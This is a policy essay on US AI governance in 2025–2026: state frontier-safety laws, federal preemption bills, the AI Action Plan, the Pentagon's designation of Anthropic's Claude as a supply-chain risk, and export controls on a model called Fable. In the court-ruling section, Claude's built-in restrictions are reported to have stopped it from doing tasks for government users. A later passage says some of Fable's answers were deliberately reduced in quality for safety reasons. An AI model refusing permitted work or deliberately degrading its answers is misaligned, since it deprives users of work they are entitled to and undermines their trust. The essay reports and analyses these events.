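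Ball said that the idea had gained more momentum than he would have guessed a year earlier. Connecticut and Virginia had authorized studies or pilot programs, and a pending bill in Ohio would go further than any existing measure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published documents favorable to the general approach. Under Ball's original plan, developers would volunteer for audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits, but Illinois makes the audit compulsory. Developers there can't forgo an audit, but the requirement doesn't by itself stop them from picking a lenient auditor.

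### The moratorium and the federal bills

While Ball was at the White House, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked nearly all state laws aimed specifically at AI but spared general laws, such as those against fraud. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that it would have replaced the blocked laws with "essentially nothing", which helps explain why the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

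President Trump renewed the push for federal preemption in November 2025, when he demanded "one Federal Standard", and signed an executive order on the subject the next month, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress. Some prominent Republicans opposed the push. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* named Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who wanted states to be able to protect consumers when there are no federal rules.

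After leaving government, Ball published a draft federal statute in his newsletter. It combined transparency duties for the largest developers with a temporary bar on state rules in a few areas, such as algorithmic pricing and mental health. This differed greatly from his position in the 2024 Lawfare article, when he wanted Congress to take AI safety regulation away from the states. By June 2026 he considered the frontier safety laws the best written of all state AI laws and said that most strong supporters of preemption were attacking the wrong laws. The laws had changed, since SB 53 lacks the liability rules that had worried him in SB 1047. He had also stopped doubting the danger, and said that cyber and biological risks were "clearly not fake anymore".

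Ball's complaint about the supporters of preemption is only partly fair. The 2025 moratorium would have covered therapy and pricing laws as well as frontier laws, and Trump's order singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Ball's description fits the next major proposal better. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The frontier laws regulate AI development.

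The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, while Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the same outlet that it would trade away existing and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. She said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". By contrast, a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would preempt state laws only where they conflict with its provisions, and states could still adopt stronger protections, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

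People who want to keep state laws can argue that states often try policies before Congress does. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes four provisions in the Obernolte-Trahan draft: published safety information, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verifiers. States had already tried versions of all four, and a three-year freeze could prevent the next useful experiment. States can also act when Congress does nothing, as has been the case most of the time so far.

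Supporters of broad preemption can answer that when a state experiments with regulating a frontier developer, its mistakes affect the whole country, including people who had no vote on the law, because the company trains one model for everyone. Ball originally made this argument, and the similarity of the current laws doesn't refute it, because a fourth state could pass a very different one. For smaller companies, complying with dozens of laws on deepfakes, pricing and therapy may cost more than complying with any single strict law. The argument for one national rule is good, but it justifies removing state protections only if Congress replaces them with adequate ones.

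Congress has offered more in return for preemption over time. In July 2026, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. The Senate draft is some evidence for Calvin's 2024 warning that defeating a modest law could lead to a harsher one.

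Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, so the state laws remained in place. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks the new majority could bring a federal standard.

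## The AI Action Plan and federal power over frontier models

The executive branch can make a good deal of AI policy without Congress. When Ball drafted the AI Action Plan in 2025, he limited it to steps that federal agencies could take without new laws. A year later, senior officials in the same administration were using federal power over frontier models in ways that Ball thought contradicted the plan's spirit.

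### How Ball wrote the plan

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that he had drafted two-thirds to three-quarters of the plan within about three weeks of starting the job. He compared that draft to a blurry image, which comments from other agencies brought into focus. Normally, the White House would have invited every interested agency to discuss the whole document. Ball showed most agencies only the parts that concerned them, because he feared a larger committee would kill the more unusual ideas. He could do this because the plan only makes recommendations. The executive orders President Trump signed alongside it are binding, and they went through the usual process.

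White House staff are not allowed to use language models on their work computers, a restriction Ball traced to a post-Watergate records law. He said that AI wrote none of the Action Plan's text and was given none of it before its release. But he did describe general ideas to AI models and have them simulate meetings with other agencies. A model might play a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission who is skeptical of a young adviser's idea. Ball thought these simulations could replace the first couple of real meetings.

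The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar has roughly a dozen objectives, each with a short explanation and a list of actions for agencies. Few American laws restricted AI development at the time, so in the first pillar Ball was more concerned with getting people to use AI. One action was to ask the public which existing rules made that harder. For example, some laws require a human to survey a construction site, even if drones could monitor it continuously.

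On infrastructure, Ball talked mostly about electricity. The grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so it has spare capacity most of the time. He cited a Duke University report that estimated data centers could free up 76 gigawatts by agreeing to cut their demand for 0.25 percent of the year. Federal regulators could reward data centers that agreed by letting them connect to the grid sooner.

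The third pillar included selling American AI abroad. Ball said the Biden administration had badly damaged America's reputation with its "diffusion rule", which put Brazil and India in a second tier of trust for exports of AI chips. He wanted the United States to treat all countries except strategic adversaries equally as customers.

### What Washington understood about AI

Ball said the political right was still undecided about AI. Many Republicans had the traditional instinct to leave business alone. Others distrusted AI companies because they believed social media platforms had suppressed conservative opinions. Ball shared that belief but told them to stop "fighting the last battle". Many conservatives also worried about what chatbots might do to children, and Ball was angry at large companies that offered AI pornography.

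Ball noticed that conservatives who started with political bias soon arrived at the standard questions of AI safety. To know whether a model will slant its answers, they had to ask what values it has and whether it will do what its users intend. Ball said many people on the right would have dismissed such questions as left-wing doom-mongering a year earlier. He thought the Republican Party might eventually become the better home for people worried about AI safety. Most voters still cared far more about immigration and the economy, but he expected a scandal or crisis to change that.

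Labenz asked what AI companies told the government in secret briefings. Ball said they did share some confidential information, but nobody presented a road map to AGI. Companies knew that officials leak. In one week, twenty officials might ask a company how much electricity it would need, each unaware of the others. An official who wanted to ask ten companies the same question first had to go through a lengthy approval process under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Researchers who had once talked freely to Ball now wanted their policy staff in the room, and the policy staff wanted a script. He suspected that he had known more about the labs before he joined the government.

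Ball cites this ignorance as a reason not to have officials define good safety practice. It also supports requiring the labs to tell the government more, as the state transparency laws now do.

### Ball's review of the plan

In June 2026, Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the government had completed perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the AI Action Plan, which he considered good progress for 11 months. He was pleased with the military's adoption of AI and with forthcoming federal rules on connecting large electricity users to the grid. Outsiders can't fully check his estimate because some of the work is classified.

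He was more critical of the document itself. He said it read like three dozen separate objectives, and that with two more months he would have tied them together into one strategy. He also ran out of time for detailed case studies. He had wanted to examine what the federal government could do about hospital record-keeping, and how the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a huge health system, could experiment with AI in medical care.

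A more serious omission was AI governance, which the plan barely covered. Ball said the subject had been hard to raise inside the administration in 2025, and that he thought much of it belonged to Congress. He now wished he had included more advice on how not to panic when AI became frightening. Officials needed this advice after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. Ball said cabinet secretaries reacted without consulting the plan, although they were now reinventing some of its ideas, such as building technical expertise in government.

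### The Anthropic designation

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

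Hegseth used a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology that someone might sabotage or otherwise manipulate to disrupt its use. The agency head must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Ball called the designation an "unforced error" and said the government could have dealt with its concerns in a thousand other ways. But canceling Anthropic's contract alone might not have been enough, because contractors could still have used Claude in the department's systems.

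In September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel sided with the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it found that the department had acted over a contract term, not the company's support for AI regulation.

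Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits a law about sabotage better than the majority's, although the words "otherwise manipulate" give the majority some support. In August, District Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in a related case. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model.

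Ball does take sabotage seriously. In 2025 he defended Trump's order on political bias in the AI that agencies buy, partly because he could imagine a hostile company secretly tampering with the administration's models. Anthropic had done nearly the opposite by putting its restrictions in the contract.

Ball had predicted in June that Anthropic would appeal if it lost, and that the Supreme Court would either rule or decline to hear the case by the summer of 2027. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had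 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Ball said other agencies had kept using Claude. Even the National Security Agency (NSA), formally part of the Department of War, still had a contract and had reportedly honored Anthropic's limits. If so, the department will find it harder to argue that those limits made Claude too risky to use.

### Classified testing before release

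Ball's second complaint was about an executive order on cybersecurity. He approved of its measures to fix flaws in critical software. But the order also created a voluntary program to test models 30 days before release. By Ball's account, most of the details were to be classified and the intelligence agencies would run the tests, with the NSA probably taking the lead. As Labenz understood it, the program took work away from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body.

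Ball said the NSA had the government's best cyber expertise, which is a good reason to involve it, and called its people "quite excellent". But he worried that the program might lead to officials deciding in secret which capabilities the public may use, after testing models the public doesn't know exist against standards nobody may disclose. He didn't much blame the people involved. He pictured about 20 officials, 15 of whom knew little about AI, improvising a system of AI governance.

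The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models is much stricter than voluntary testing, but Congress would debate it in public, as Ball wanted.

### The export controls on Claude Fable

About a week before the June interview, the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable, a new and unusually capable Anthropic model. Ball said the government gave 90 minutes' notice. The controls applied to everyone who was not a "US person", but Americans lost Fable too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality that quickly. Ball had briefly used the model to analyze a 70-page rebuttal of his testimony in a regulatory case. He said this was the first time AI users had to go back to a less capable model.

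He believed that officials wanted Fable off the market and had used the one tool they were sure would work. As he told it, their explanation kept changing. At first they complained that they couldn't get Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the phone quickly. Then they pointed to a jailbreak. A few days later, they objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean phone operator, which they said had links to China. Anthropic had announced weeks earlier that it was extending access to some companies in allied countries. Ball thought it perfectly reasonable to help such a company protect its network.

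Ball saw a mixture of real security concern, ignorance about frontier AI and political hostility to Anthropic, and said he couldn't tell how much each had mattered. Different officials may have had different worries, so the changing explanations don't prove that the security concern was invented. But they left other developers unsure how to avoid the same treatment. Ball's criticism of the ban is more credible because he was about to join a competitor that stood to gain from Fable's absence.

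Fable did return, and in November Anthropic announced a newer public version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The ban's damage abroad may last longer. Ball had spent months assuring foreigners, especially Europeans, that the United States wouldn't turn off its models whenever it got angry, and the ban seemed to confirm their fears. It was also harsher than the Biden rule he had criticized, which at least sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them.

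### Ball's case against a government monopoly

Ball thinks of a society as a computer with many processors. When AI gains a new ability, millions of people work out what to do about it, and public debate lets lawmakers use what those people learn. A few busy officials who decide in secret don't get that help. In June 2026, the officials making these decisions reminded Ball of Washington in the spring of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. He thought they were wasting time on questions that AI policy experts had already made progress on. He also feared what a government with sole control of the best AI could do to civil liberties, and said he would object no matter who was president.

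Ball also made a political argument for wide access. If every bank, university and major industry depends on the labs' best models, the labs will have many more allies against a government takeover than if only the government, the labs and a few favored companies have those models. He wants people to see AI as a form of capital, not as one more industry with its own lobbyists. He cited the historian Charles Tilly, who described how European states and merchants came to need each other despite constant tension.

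The Anthropic case gives this idea some support. Trade associations, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Ball's think tank all filed briefs for the company. But the panel ruled for the government. Ball may also overestimate how much customers care about who owns a lab. A bank that relies on AI might accept a government takeover that kept the models running.

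Labenz pressed Ball on what power the labs would have in a dispute with the government. Ball said they would have some because their models are useful to the military and the intelligence agencies. He said one smaller agency would need eight million human analysts to go through the data it collects in a year. He said the researchers also gave the labs power, because they might rebel if their company gave in. Labenz replied that automated AI research would make a threat to quit less powerful, and that the government might already have a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on its classified servers.

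Ball answered mainly that the government would still need enormous computing power. Under the Defense Production Act, it could make cloud companies serve it first, though it would have to pay market rates. He admitted that this was legally possible and trusted that officials would not want to kill "the goose that lays the golden egg". He never really answered Labenz's point that researchers will have much less power over their employers if AI can do their jobs. The Action Plan may also encourage a takeover in an emergency, because Ball said it obliquely mentions the military commandeering the country's data centers in a national crisis.

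The case for restricting some capabilities is also serious, because attackers can use a model that finds software flaws as soon as they get access, while defenders need time to fix those flaws. Ball accepts part of this case. He defended Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to selected companies, and he said national security made the near-term outlook for openly released digital models "pretty rough". His argument is therefore stronger against secrecy than against restriction. The government could tell the public that a model exists, what kind of danger testers found and who may use it, while still withholding the exact tests and the dangerous capability.

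### Recursive self-improvement and internal deployment

Testing before release may also come too late, because internal deployment can begin months earlier. Ball noted that Anthropic had early versions of Mythos in January 2026. He complained that government rules all take effect at public release. That was slightly overstated, since California's SB 53 also covers internal deployment, though it only requires companies to report the risks. The break-in at Hugging Face a month after the interview showed that a model can do harm outside a company without any customer using it.

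Ball expects some of the most important internal decisions to involve recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. That September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal.

Ball didn't think this had to mean a sudden break. People can use any general-purpose technology to improve that technology, and he said developers had been using AI models to build better ones since at least GPT-4. He thought the effect might be about as large as the jump in test scores after companies introduced reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering, or perhaps 30 percent larger. But he considered a sudden leap plausible, and said that even a 10 or 20 percent chance was high enough to start planning. He thought labs should decide in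 advance what would count as evidence of a leap, how they would respond and when they would go to the government.

The labs could respond by slowing down together. Ball was skeptical of this but wanted it to be possible. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. He suggested that the Federal Trade Commission publish a letter promising not to act against companies that coordinate for a few specific safety reasons. The letter would have to be narrow. Anthropic had reduced the quality of some of Fable's answers in the name of safety. Ball considered this a clear violation of consumer protection law and said it would be wildly anticompetitive for several companies to agree to do the same. Even a well-written letter would not stop the Justice Department, a state attorney general or a private company from suing, and it would not give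 the leading lab a reason to slow down.

Labenz's main objection was to the race itself. Researchers had told him that recursive self-improvement might be a turning point after which events become very strange, so the starting conditions have to be right, and they weren't confident it would go well. He told Ball that listeners worried about arms races would be surprised to hear that competition makes things better. Ball explained that he had been talking about competition to produce good policy ideas, then moved on to why he expected progress to be gradual. But gradual progress doesn't remove the danger Labenz described, because a lab that fears falling a few months behind still has a reason to cut safety testing short.

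Ball said that the companies would sometimes have to act against their own interests. He had the impression that people in the labs weren't sure they had a real plan for recursive self-improvement, or that they would follow it if they did. Labenz said the labs' record of following their governance plans was "not amazing". Ball replied that rigid promises can also do harm when so much is uncertain, but he expected part of his new job to be persuading OpenAI to follow its own plan.
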